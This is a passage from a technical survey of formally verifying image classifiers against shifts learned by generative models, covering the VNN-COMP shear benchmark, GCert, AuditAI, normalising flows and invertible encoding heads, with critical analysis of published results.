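All four had between 97.0% and 97.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, so standard accuracy would not have revealed these differences. Model-based augmentation did best on every measure of shear. It was the only method that used knowledge of the shift, and the test images also came from a generative model of shear, so some of its advantage could come from learning the quirks of generated images rather than shear itself. Testing the classifiers on digits slanted by the formula would have helped separate the two.

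Adversarial training improved on ordinary training even though it used only pixel perturbations. Wong and Kolter saw a similar benefit on CIFAR-10. When attacked within their learned perturbation set at a radius of 3.9, two classifiers trained against pixel perturbations kept 48.1% and 50.7% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for an ordinarily trained classifier. Pixel robustness therefore seems to help against some learned shifts, although earlier results from attacks through a normalising flow suggested the opposite on the same dataset.

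The classifiers trained with invariant risk minimisation and with adversarial training had nearly the same accuracy on generated images and nearly the same certified rate at $\delta = 0.05$, but at $\delta = 0.1$ one had half the certified rate of the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy under a shift is a poor substitute for verification. The results support this, but they don't prove that one classifier is half as robust as the other, because a classifier can also have a low certified rate when its internal ranges are wide and the verifier can't finish in time.

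These percentages also vary between experiments. The ordinary classifier's rate is 73.2% at $\delta = 0.05$, but it was 76 out of 100 at $\delta = 0.1$ in the earlier count, which used the same architectures and the same shift. For a fixed classifier and generator, a larger set can't be easier to certify. The classifiers, images or verification settings must therefore have differed, and a gap of ten points between training methods might disappear with new training runs.

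### The shear benchmark in the verification competition

Wu and colleagues' shear problem is also a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, under the name dist_shift_2023. Brix and colleagues describe it as a generator joined to an MNIST classifier. The verifier must prove that the classifier is correct on every image from a latent ball around the average shear. The competition lists 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of the fixed clean image, so only the eight latent coordinates vary. The 2026 edition has 72 properties and a total time limit of six hours, an average of five minutes per property, which is a quarter of the time Wu and colleagues allowed.

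In 2024, six of the eight tools entered this benchmark: α,β-CROWN, CORA, Marabou, NeuralSAT, NNV and PyRAT. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 1,200 on the 12 benchmarks of the regular track. It must have had the best score on each, including shear, possibly tied with another tool. Marabou, whose developers proposed the benchmark, can at most have equalled it. Because the scores are relative, α,β-CROWN could have solved all the properties or only a few more than its rivals.

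α,β-CROWN's later overall wins are even less informative about shear. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks across its two tracks, and a tool could win overall without leading on all of them. The rankings therefore don't show whether verifiers have improved on learned shear since 2024.

More tools can at least attempt the problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, 11 of the 13 tools in 2026 entered the shear benchmark. The other two, Bright and nnenum, are designed for ReLU networks. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It is meant partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, so its score on shear would be a useful measure of how much the more complex methods add.

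A competition tool can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the input set, searches for extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if all the outputs it found are acceptable. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Such a search may often be right on a problem with only eight varying inputs, but it does not certify the property.

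The 2026 competition also tightened its rules on counterexamples. Previous editions allowed small violations of the input limits to accommodate rounding errors, so a latent code just outside the ball could count as a counterexample to a property that was true inside it. The code must now satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only when a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is allowed, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool for claiming a proof.

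The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties that involve several networks, but the shear benchmark still joins the generator and classifier into one file. With the new format, its designers could keep the two separate and test many classifiers against the same learned shift. On any given image, $\delta$ would then at least mean the same thing for every classifier.

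## How is a latent direction made to change one attribute and nothing else?

Wong and Kolter learned each shift from pairs of images that showed the decoder what should change. Ordinary photographs don't come in such pairs, and a straight line through the latent space of a generator trained on them often changes several attributes together. Yuan and colleagues give the example of interpolating between two faces that differ in orientation, where the faces in between may also change gender. A path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees could even include one rotated by 90. Interpolation also requires an image at each end, so making a dog lie down requires a picture of it lying down, which may not be available.

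A certificate for such a path is still valid for the images on it, but if the proof fails, the cause may be the change of gender and not the turn of the head. Yuan and colleagues' framework, GCert, therefore replaces the second photograph with a direction. It starts from the code $z$ of an image and generates

$$G(z + t\hat{s}), \qquad 0 \le t \le \delta_{\max},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is a unit vector. Yuan and colleagues set two requirements. Independence means that moving along $\hat{s}$ changes only the intended attribute. Continuity means that the segment generates all the intermediate images and no others.

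### Directions from the Jacobian

The Jacobian $J$ of the generator at $z$ lists how fast each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A small step $\Delta z$ changes the image by about $J\Delta z$, which has squared length $\Delta z^\top J^\top J \Delta z$. The matrix $J^\top J$ therefore determines which latent directions change the image most.

GCert splits $J^\top J$ into a low-rank matrix and a remainder that it treats as noise. A singular value decomposition of the low-rank matrix gives orthogonal unit vectors. If the rank is $r$, moving the latent code along any of the first $r$ vectors changes the image, and GCert treats each of these vectors as a separate attribute. Moving along the others should leave the image unchanged. Yuan and colleagues found about 35 directions for 256-by-256-pixel faces, but only two to four for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attributes come without labels,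 so someone has to look at the images to identify them.

The number of directions depends partly on the strength of the regularisation. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) tested the factorisation that GCert adopts from an earlier method, LowRankGAN. The estimated rank kept falling as the regularisation became stronger, and didn't level off until the discarded part was more than half the size of the original matrix.

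Orthogonal directions also need not correspond to separate attributes. Suppose a generator has two latent coordinates and outputs one mouth pixel and one hair pixel,

$$m = z_1, \qquad h = z_1 + z_2.$$

The decomposition gives the directions $(0.85, 0.53)$ and $(0.53, -0.85)$. A unit step along the first changes $m$ by 0.85 and $h$ by 1.38, and a unit step along the second changes them by 0.53 and −0.32, so each direction changes both attributes. Changing only the hair requires moving along $(0, 1)$, and changing only the mouth requires moving along $(1, -1)$. These two directions aren't orthogonal, so no method that requires orthogonal directions can find both.

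GCert has a better method for attributes confined to one region of the image. It computes one Jacobian for that region and another for the background, then projects each direction that changes the region onto the directions that leave the background unchanged. In the example, $(1, 0)$ changes the mouth, and $(1, -1)$ leaves the hair unchanged. Projecting the first onto the second gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which changes the mouth by 0.5 without changing the hair.

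The projection is needed in real generators too. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) shows that the directions in StyleGAN that most change the mouth can also change the colour of the face. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) uses the same kind of projection to make local edits with diffusion models. But the projection can't separate attributes such as age and gender, which affect many of the same pixels. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near the starting code, while the certificate covers a whole segment, so a direction that doesn't change the background at first may change it further along.

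### Retraining the generator for continuity

Even a well-chosen direction may pass through sudden changes. Yuan and colleagues show that in BigGAN, a large GAN for photographs, two nearby codes can produce very different images. They reduce such jumps by retraining the generator to shorten the path of images between latent points. In each training step, they pick two random codes $z_0$ and $z_T$ and a point $z_t$ at a fraction $\lambda$ of the way between them, and add the penalty

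$$\|\lambda G(z_T) + (1-\lambda)G(z_0) - G(z_t)\|.$$

(The published formula has a minus sign before $(1-\lambda)$, presumably a misprint, because it would penalise the generator even at $\lambda = 0$, where the middle image is the starting image.)

The penalty is zero when the middle image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the other two. For two poses of a head, this blend is a double exposure, which the generator should avoid. Yuan and colleagues keep the generator's original training loss, which favours realistic images, so the retrained model is a compromise between that loss and the penalty. Their example digits rotate rather than fade into each other. Still, a low penalty alone isn't evidence that the intermediate images are correct.

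GCert also replaces the sigmoid or tanh in the generator's last layer with a straight line clipped at both ends, which two ReLUs can compute. With ReLUs in its other layers, the generator is then piecewise linear, so ExactLine can analyse the segment exactly.

### What GCert certified

Yuan and colleagues used a different generator for each of five datasets: DCGAN for MNIST digits, BigGAN for CIFAR-10, WGAN for 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces, StyleGAN for larger faces and CycleGAN for driving scenes. They used the larger faces only to demonstrate the edits, because those images were too big for existing verifiers. For rotation, translation, scaling and shear, they added transformed images to the training data. For weather and artistic styles, they trained one generator per style, with an extra input that controls the style's strength. CycleGAN learns from two unpaired collections, such as sunny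 and rainy photographs.

The GCert paper's introduction claims that GCert represents geometric changes about 60% more tightly than the best earlier method, DeepG, which encloses the exact formula for a rotation or translation in linear bounds. On 100 digits, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert for rotations of up to 30 degrees. For translations of up to four pixels, the gaps were 0.144 and 0.087. DeepG's gaps are therefore 60% to 66% larger than GCert's, which makes GCert's about 40% smaller.

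A smaller set is better only if it still contains every rotated image. DeepG's bounds provably do, while GCert's contain only what the generator produces. Some of the 40% difference may come from removing images that aren't rotations, and some from leaving out images that are rotations. GCert took about 0.2 seconds per image and DeepG over 2 seconds, but GCert ran on a graphics card and DeepG on ordinary processors. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that GCert is faster.

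With ExactLine as the verifier, they then measured how far each of 100 digits could change before the classifier's answer did. The averages were:

| MNIST classifier | Rotation | Translation | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% | 1.76 s |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% | 3.86 s |
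| The same, trained on transformed digits | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% | 3.85 s |

The order of the classifiers is plausible, since convolutions and training on transformed digits should both help. These figures are easier to interpret than most latent certificates because they are in degrees and pixels. The last classifier's average of exactly 90.0° looks like the upper limit of the search, so its true tolerance may be higher.

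For faces, GCert passed its directions to GenProve, which bounded the fraction of each path on which a network keeps its answer about whether two photographs show the same person. Across 100 pairs, the average bounds were 97.6% to 100% for orientation, 95.0% to 98.1% for hair colour and 90.3% to 95.2% for nose size. They were lower for changes to the eyes, which included adding glasses, at 60.3% to 69.7%.

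The driving experiment used AI², an incomplete verifier, to check whether a network kept its steering decision on 500 road scenes. It certified 97.5% of images in light rain, 70.9% in heavy rain, 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. The remaining images may include real failures and cases where the bounds were too loose to certify them.

### Is the certification sound and complete?

Yuan and colleagues present GCert as the first complete certification for such a wide range of visible changes. When GCert uses ExactLine and a piecewise-linear generator, it is sound and complete for the images that the generator produces on the segment, apart from rounding error. For their broader claim to hold, the segment must also contain exactly the images of the intended change, such as every rotation up to 30 degrees and nothing else.

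Their argument for this relies on a two-sided bound. For some constant $C$ and all codes $z$ and $z'$, they require

$$\frac{1}{C}\|z - z'\| \;\le\; d(G(z), G(z')) \;\le\; C\|z - z'\|,$$

where $d$ measures how different two images are in meaning. They argue that if the segment missed an intended image, two different codes would have to produce the same image, which the left inequality forbids. But the missing image might come from a single code off the segment, or from no code at all. The left inequality also conflicts with the method for local changes, which needs latent directions that leave the image unchanged. Along those directions, the distance between codes grows while the distance between images stays at zero. The bound could at most hold along the other directions.

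They also argue that an unwanted image could appear on the segment only after a sudden jump, which the right-hand inequality rules out. This argument excludes a digit suddenly turning by 90 degrees, but not hair gradually darkening as a head turns. Excluding the change in hair color would require independence, which orthogonality doesn't guarantee.

The two-sided bound isn't proved for the trained generators. Its derivation in the appendix assumes that training has already bounded the Jacobian, but the continuity penalty acts on randomly sampled codes, and a low average penalty doesn't limit the worst case between them. Yuan and colleagues also estimated $C$ from 10,000 inputs and found values between 2 and 5, but the largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum.

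Yuan and colleagues' direct tests are better evidence. They drew the smallest rectangle around each digit and checked whether its angle, position and size changed as intended. Rotation, translation and scaling didn't affect one another, and all 10,000 checks of intermediate images passed. But a rectangle can't show whether a 3 is gradually turning into an 8. The checks also covered rotations of only up to 30 degrees, while all four classifiers had average tolerances above 40 degrees. There were no similar measurements for eyes, hair or weather, because the correct images are hard to obtain.

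The GCert paper acknowledges that GCert can't certify changes missing from the generator's training data. For example, an attacker might fool a face recogniser by opening a person's eyes when the generator has only learned from faces with closed eyes. The paper considers this outside the scope of any verifier, since no tool claims to cover properties it hasn't checked. It suggests retraining the generator on the missing change and reports that a few dozen images are enough. In an experiment with synthetic rectangles, the generator could produce intermediate amounts of a change but couldn't exceed the largest amount in its training data. The paper's answer is fair as long as users know what the training data contained, because a certificate labelled "eye opening" doesn't specify how far the eyes opened.

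### AuditAI's unit tests

GCert analyses a classifier that has already been trained. AuditAI, the framework in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, also trains the classifier so that the proofs are more likely to succeed. An auditor first writes a unit test, such as "the answer about glasses doesn't change while the face is within 30 degrees of the camera". AuditAI turns this test into a range for the latent coordinates that control pose and keeps the coordinates for glasses fixed. For faces and towers, the latent coordinates were found with existing methods for StyleGAN.

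The classifier and the generative model share an encoder, whose latent code goes both to the image generator and to a small network that predicts the label. The verifier only has to bound this small network, which has five fully connected layers, so it avoids the precision losses that would accumulate in the image generator. The proof also doesn't require the generated images to be realistic, although the encoder must still place real changes of pose inside the chosen range.

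Training combines three losses. One rewards correct labels and another maintains the generative model. The third uses interval and linear bounds to compute worst-case scores over the latent range, and penalises the classifier if they give the wrong label. The table shows the verified error, the percentage of test images for which the bounds could not prove the correct answer. Each radius has its own classifier:

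| Test | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 1.5$ | $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: pneumonia | 2 | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| Faces: glasses, varying pose | 1 | 20 | 37 | 48 |
| Faces: glasses, varying expression | 1 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| Towers: vegetation, varying cloud | 2 | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Towers: vegetation, varying brightness | 1 | 18 | 35 | 49 |

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was harder. Over 100 classes, the verified error rose from 20% at a radius of 0.005 to 89% at 0.02. According to the paper's introduction, classifiers trained with AuditAI tolerate 25% larger pixel changes than those trained on pixel perturbations, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. But the experiments section reports a 20% improvement and gives 88% as the verified error, so the classifiers compared have proofs for only about 12% of images.

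Larger latent ranges can also change the correct label. An existing pneumonia detector recognised 85% of the generated pneumonia X-rays at radius 0.5 but only 75% at radius 2. Some of the additional failures may be images that no longer show pneumonia, and a certificate covering them would require the classifier to give the wrong answer. In a separate study, people could barely distinguish generated X-rays from real ones up to radius 1, but at radius 4 they identified them correctly more than 70% of the time. AuditAI's developers recommend leaving out certificates for such unrealistic ranges.

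After verification, the user receives a specification sheet with a range for each tested coordinate, and can encode a new image to check whether its coordinates fall within those ranges. This check is a useful warning, but it doesn't extend the proof to the new image. Suppose the training codes for pose have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each certificate covers 0.5 on either side of one code. The paper's formula then gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5. A new face's pose can fall within this range while its other coordinates form a combination that no proof covers.

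AuditAI's classifier did somewhat better on unfamiliar data, with 84% accuracy for pneumonia on 5,000 chest X-rays from another collection, compared with 80% for a classifier trained on pixel perturbations. In another test, the researchers changed the brightness of 1,000 certified images directly in pixel space and counted 96 as open to attack at latent radius 0.5. Some of the 96 may have been safe, because the verifier used to identify them can give loose bounds.

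### Latent noise and deliberate changes

If latent directions mix attributes, random latent noise and deliberate changes to named attributes may test different things. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in their 2026 study of concept bottlenecks. They inserted an extra encoder and decoder into the middle of a generator to represent each concept, such as a visible feature of a bird, as a pair of numbers. Swapping the two numbers switches the concept on or off before the generator finishes the image.

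For a standard classifier, the results on everyday objects, with 18 concepts, and birds, with 15, were:

| Change | Objects: concepts changed | Objects: labels changed | Birds: concepts changed | Birds: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.67 | 0% | 0.79 | 42.2% |
| Latent noise, $\epsilon = 0.8$ | 8.36 | 0.02% | 4.10 | 92.6% |
| 1 deliberate change | 1 | 0% | 1 | 42.7% |
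| 5 deliberate changes | 5 | 0.72% | 5 | 77.7% |
| 10 deliberate changes | 10 | 6.22% | 10 | 90.0% |

On objects, latent noise that altered about eight concepts almost never changed the label, while ten deliberate changes did so in about 6% of cases. On birds, noise that altered about four concepts was more disruptive than five deliberate changes. The number of altered concepts is therefore a poor measure of how severe a test is. This may be because deliberately changing concepts at random creates unusual combinations, which noise tends to avoid. Bird species may also differ in details that the 15 concepts don't describe but that noise can alter. The counts for deliberate changes include only the concepts that Zhang and colleagues swapped, not any other changes in the finished image.

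The two kinds of change also lead to different certificates. To certify deliberate changes, Zhang and colleagues used randomised smoothing that switches each concept with a fixed probability instead of adding Gaussian noise. At a probability of 20%, the smoothed classifier for objects could tolerate any three concept changes on average. The classifier for birds could tolerate almost none at any setting, although latent smoothing still gave it a positive average radius. A certificate for a latent ball therefore doesn't imply robustness to a single named change, which may lie far outside the ball.

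The choice of what to attack can change which of two classifiers is more robust. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the bird classifiers through the generator, the one that predicts concepts first was more robust than the standard classifier to attacks on the latent code, but less robust to attacks on the concepts.

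## How can a certificate apply to a real image rather than its reconstruction?

A well-chosen latent direction controls how the generated images differ, but the certificate still covers only generated images. To certify a photograph $x$ with an autoencoder, the verifier starts from the code $E(x)$ and proves that the classifier is correct on $G(z)$ for every $z$ in a set around that code. The code at the centre decodes to the reconstruction $G(E(x))$, which usually differs from $x$. Because of this difference, called the reconstruction gap, the photograph may lie outside the certified set of images. Parameshwaran and Wang's 2025 method has the same limitation because it also joins a VAE decoder to the network under test.

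The gap between an image and its reconstruction is large by the standards of robustness verification. On 64-by-64-pixel faces, one of the deeper decoders that Hanspal and Lomuscio trained had a typical error of 0.053 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 7 of the 255 brightness levels, while the GenBaB tests on CIFAR-10 certified changes of at most one level. A pixel certificate around the reconstruction would therefore rarely cover the original photograph.

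Running the classifier on $x$ checks the photograph but not its variations. If the decoder smooths away a pair of thin-rimmed glasses, it does so in every pose, so the proof covers only a head turning without glasses. Hanspal and Lomuscio note that if a decoder can't reproduce an attribute, verification may wrongly suggest that the classifier is invariant to it. One could add the missing detail, $x - G(E(x))$, to every generated image. This would include the photograph in the set with almost no extra computation for the verifier, but the glasses would stay at the same position in the image while the head turned.

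### Exact codes from a normalising flow

A normalising flow has no reconstruction gap in exact arithmetic, because its generator is the inverse of its encoder. Any latent set that contains the code of the photograph also generates the photograph. Many flows use coupling layers, which split their input into two parts and change only one of them. An additive coupling layer computes

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2 + t(x_1),$$

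where $t$ can be any neural network. Nobody has to invert $t$. Since $z_1$ equals $x_1$, the generator can compute $t(z_1)$ and subtract it from $z_2$. An affine coupling layer also multiplies each entry of $x_2$ by the output of another network,

$$z_2 = x_2 \odot s(x_1) + t(x_1),$$

so the generator has to divide by $s(z_1)$.

This division makes verification harder. The numerator and denominator both depend on the latent code, so the flow is no longer piecewise linear, and ExactLine can't analyse it. Dividing also amounts to multiplying by a reciprocal, and linear bounds on products can be loose. Suppose one factor ranges from −1 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 1.5. When the factors are 0 and 1, their product is 0, but the tightest linear bounds allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5. Additive coupling avoids the problem because it stays piecewise linear if $t$ is a ReLU network.

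Both kinds of flow still need a latent code with as many dimensions as the image. If every latent coordinate can vary, a zonotope for a 64-by-64 colour image has at least 12,288 columns and takes about 600 megabytes of memory, before the verifier adds any columns for undecided neurons.

### When the inverse fails numerically

The inverse is exact in theory, but rounding can make it inaccurate in practice. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, give an example in which every affine layer multiplies $x_2$ by 0.1 and adds a constant. Over ten layers, the encoder shrinks any difference in $x_2$ by a factor of $10^{10}$ and the generator enlarges it by the same factor, so a rounding error of $10^{-8}$ in the code becomes an error of 100 in the image.

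The same failure occurs in trained flows. Behrmann and colleagues encoded and decoded images with Glow, a well-known flow, trained on CIFAR-10. The average error on CIFAR-10 images was only 0.00006. But the reconstruction contained infinite or undefined values for 25% of images from a collection of places, 37% of textures, 39% of images from tinyImageNet (another set of small photographs) and all images of random noise. A Residual Flow, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch or shrink its input, never failed in this way, but its average error on CIFAR-10 was 0.029, more than 400 times Glow's.

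These results matter for certification because people often want certificates for images unlike the training data. A user can detect the problem for a particular photograph by decoding its computed code and comparing the result with the original, but this check doesn't cover the other codes in the latent set. Some codes drawn from the base distribution of a flow that Behrmann and colleagues trained on faces decoded to images with undefined pixels.

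Behrmann and colleagues prove that additive coupling layers have a global limit on how much they and their inverses can magnify errors, and that affine layers have no such limit. Additive coupling is therefore better for numerical stability as well as for verification. But the limit can be high, and additive flows became unstable when Behrmann and colleagues trained them purely as GANs.

### Has anyone verified a classifier through a flow?

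In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) shrank handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained an additive flow with three coupling layers for each digit. They joined the flow for zeros to classifiers with 1 to 15 layers and proved that the classifiers correctly label every zero generated from a latent set. Both of their verifiers, Marabou and the zonotope-based ERAN, finished within seconds, and the running time grew only linearly with the classifier's depth. Larger latent sets were harder to verify, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on one that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

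The latent set in this experiment doesn't surround the code of a test image. It is part of the set of codes that generate the most likely digits. Additive coupling doesn't stretch or compress volumes, and the flow's remaining layers stretch them by a constant factor. The probability density of an image is therefore a fixed multiple of the density of its code, and the most likely images come from the most likely codes. Abu Zaid and colleagues draw the codes from a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on $|z_1| + \dots + |z_d|$. The most likely 1% of images then come from the set

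$$\{z : |z_1| + \dots + |z_d| \le r\}$$

for a suitable $r$. Linear constraints describe this set exactly, so a constraint solver can use it directly. VAEs and GANs don't in general offer this link between a latent region and the probability of its images.

With 100 coordinates of average size 1, $r$ is about 78. The set contains typical codes, in which every coordinate is small, but it also contains corners, where one coordinate is 78 and the rest are 0. The largest coordinate in a random code from the distribution is usually around 5, so the flow has never learned to produce a sensible image from a value as extreme as 78. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to return counterexamples from these corners, and that the images there are often unrealistic. They changed the base distribution to keep codes closer to the origin, which helped. By the same calculation, this change reduces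 the corner value from 15 times the usual largest coordinate to about 6 times.

The proofs cover only part of the set because the set isn't a zonotope, so ERAN couldn't represent all of it. That part could be very small. For comparison, the largest cube centred at the origin that fits inside the set fills about $10^{-42}$ of its volume.

In the version published in 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues say their proof covers only the inputs that the flow identifies as likely. They recommend encoding real images and checking whether the sizes of their codes follow the expected distribution. In the 2024 experiments, the match was poor for the smallest codes, which make up the "most likely 1%", so the share of real digits in that set may be well above or below 1%.

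The same composed network would also accept a small latent set around a digit's exact code, and the resulting certificate would cover the test image. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for ordinary-sized photographs.

### Certificates that start from no real image

The reconstruction gap doesn't arise if the property never mentions a real image. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, define global robustness for a classifier $f$ and a separate generator $G_c$ for each class $c$. The classifier is globally robust if, for every class,

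$$P_z\big(f(G_c(z')) = c \text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \|z' - z\| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The classifier should be correct on the whole latent ball around a randomly drawn code with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

To check this, one would draw codes at random and run a verifier on the ball around each. The resulting certificate is statistical, even though each local check is deterministic. About 10,000 codes are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point. Fijalkow and Gupta estimated that one local check takes between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 checks would take about a week for a single class. They considered this infeasible for comparing several classifiers and searched only for counterexamples, which they found within a minute. *Generate and Verify* (2020) contrasts this kind of random search with its own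 use of a verifier on infinite sets of generated images.

Fijalkow and Gupta also measured accuracy on randomly generated digits. All their classifiers were more than 99% accurate on the MNIST test set, but the three with standard training were only 93% to 94% accurate on digits from a GAN that had also learned from rotated, sheared and shifted examples. The generator may have caused some of these errors. When five people looked at 100 digits from one of the generators, 4 of the digits were unrecognisable or identified incorrectly.

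Global robustness is useful for comparing classifiers, but a user with one photograph can't tell whether it resembles the generated images closely enough for the result to apply.

### Attaching an invertible head to the classifier

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) remove the decoder from the proof. They divide the classifier into its early layers $\phi$, which turn an image into a list of features, and its remaining layers $h$, so that $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. They then attach a small invertible network $e$, the encoding head, to the features. The latent code of an image is $e(\phi(x))$, and the property to verify is

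$$h(e^{-1}(z)) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

The verifier only has to bound the inverted head and the remaining layers of the classifier. If the code of a photograph lies in $Z$, inverting the head recovers exactly the features that the classifier computed from it. The certificate therefore covers the photograph itself and every other real image whose code lies in $Z$, however badly a decoder would reconstruct them.

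For example, suppose the early layers give a photograph two features, $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 1$, and the rest of the classifier computes the margin $u_1 - 2u_2 + 1$, which is 2. Let the encoding head be

$$z_1 = u_1 + u_2, \qquad z_2 = u_1 - u_2,$$

so that the photograph's code is $(4, 2)$. Inverting the head turns the margin into $-0.5z_1 + 1.5z_2 + 1$. Over the latent set $3 \le z_1 \le 5$ and $1.5 \le z_2 \le 2.5$, its minimum is 0.75, which completes the proof. A second photograph with features $(3.2, 1.1)$ has the code $(4.3, 2.1)$. This code is in the set, so the classifier must label the second photograph correctly too.

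The head must preserve the number of dimensions, but it works on features rather than pixels, so the code can be much shorter than the image. Hanspal and Lomuscio used codes of 32 to 392 dimensions for 64-by-64-pixel faces. A single layer was usually enough. One type of head consists of fully connected layers with invertible activations. These layers may be invertible in theory but not in practice, so Hanspal and Lomuscio check the singular values of the weight matrices. If the smallest singular value is 0.001, the inverse can magnify an error a thousand times. The other type is a coupling layer that replaces $s(x_1)$ with a fixed scaling vector, which removes the products that make affine coupling hard to verify.

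The encoding head is trained as part of a VAE or another generative model, with a deep decoder that is trained to reconstruct the image. This training gives the latent space its structure. After that, the decoder is only used to display counterexamples, so a more detailed decoder doesn't slow the proofs. AuditAI also left the image generator out of the proof, but it required training a classifier that takes latent codes as input. With an encoding head, developers can in principle keep an existing classifier, although Hanspal and Lomuscio note that the classifier may need to be trained together with the head if its features have lost too much information about the image.

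### The results on faces

The main comparison used a gender classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs and 100 queries on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces. Each query asked whether the classifier keeps its answer on the latent segment between a face and its mirror image. Hanspal and Lomuscio ran the same queries with the same verifier, once through separate autoencoders and once through invertible heads:

| Method | Safe | Counterexample | Undecided | Time per safe query |
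|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deep decoder | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Invertible head, 32 dimensions | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible head, 64 dimensions | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Invertible head, 192 dimensions | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Invertible head, 392 dimensions | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The three decoders had between 5,000 and 200,000 activations along the path that the verifier had to bound. The ResNet-18 decoder produced the most realistic images, but the verifier couldn't prove any query with it within 800 seconds. Anyone who uses a decoder in the proof therefore has to choose between realistic images and successful proofs.

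The invertible heads also worked with larger classifiers. On traffic signs and rendered 3D objects, Hanspal and Lomuscio verified 92 to 96 of 100 queries for ResNet-18 classifiers, in under 5 seconds each. Earlier verifiers for learned shifts had handled only classifiers with a few small layers.

### Why the counts don't rank the methods

The number of queries proved safe rose from 64 to 94, and at least 23 of the 30 additional proofs must come from the change in the latent sets rather than from a more precise verification method. This is because 29 of the deep decoder's queries had counterexamples, so even a perfect verifier could have proved at most 71 safe. The two methods use different latent spaces, so the segment between a face and its mirror image contains images with the decoder and lists of features with the invertible head.

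Segments between features can be much easier to certify. If the encoding head and the remaining layers of the classifier are all affine, the margin changes linearly along the segment. A classifier that is correct on both photographs is then correct at every point on the segment, so a proof would add nothing to testing the two photographs. The 32-dimensional pipeline is close to this case, with only one layer of 64 activations, and it had the most safe queries.

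The running times are a fairer comparison because they measure the work each method requires for a query with the same purpose, but some of the reduction from 22.3 to 0.5 seconds may come from properties that are easier to verify.

### What happens in the early layers

Because the path is short, the verifier also examines very little of the classifier. With the 64-dimensional head, the path contained 192 activations, including those in the head, so at least 96% of the classifier's ReLUs were outside it. For a larger classifier with 72,000 ReLUs, the 64-dimensional pipeline had only 64 activations, less than 0.1% as many. Attaching the head earlier brings more of the classifier into the proof but makes the latent code longer. Hanspal and Lomuscio found longer codes harder to train to represent separate attributes.

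If an image's code is in the latent set, the early layers don't need checking, because the proof covers whatever features they computed. The proof gives no guarantee for other images. In the example with two features, suppose turning the head changes the features from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$. The new code is $(6, 0)$, which is outside the certified set, and the margin is −2, so the classifier misclassifies the turned head. The proof is still valid, but a user may have read it as a certificate for small turns of the head.

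Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge a related objection, that the network under test helps to define its own test. They reply that the early layers and the encoding head can be seen as an independent encoder. On this view, the inverted head serves the same purpose as a decoder followed by the early layers, with less computation, and the method has the same form as one with a separate autoencoder.

The reply is convincing for changes that leave the early layers' features the same, because the classifier then gives both images the same answer. A separate autoencoder can fail in this case, since its reconstruction may omit a change that would have affected the classifier. The reply is weaker for changes to which the early layers are too sensitive. If a slight turn of the head produces very different features, the turned image falls outside the latent set, and the verifier never checks it. A separate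 encoder might have placed that image inside the set and exposed the failure. Robustness certification is mostly meant to find this kind of oversensitivity, so the reply does not fully answer the objection.

A simple partial remedy is to run real photographs of turned heads through the early layers and the encoding head, and count how many of their codes lie in the certified set. If the set is a segment, it will almost always contain only the codes of the two photographs at its ends, because a segment has no width. The codes of intermediate poses mostly lie close to the segment, but the certificate doesn't cover nearby points.

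A proof over a large latent ball would cover many real images. However, Hanspal and Lomuscio's proofs for 32-dimensional balls reached only $\epsilon = 0.01$, with under 10% of queries verified. Their latent codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so an interval of $\pm 0.01$ around any point contains at most 0.8% of the codes along one coordinate, and a negligible share fall within range on all 32.

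Ranges along single axes did better. When training had tied an axis to one attribute, such as rotation, many images were provably safe over almost the whole range of that axis. Along axes without such training, images were provably safe only over much shorter ranges, and moving along some of these axes changed the object's class, so the classifier should change its answer there. But a range along one axis has no width in the other directions, so it is as unlikely as a segment to contain the code of another real photograph.

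### Do the counterexamples correspond to images?

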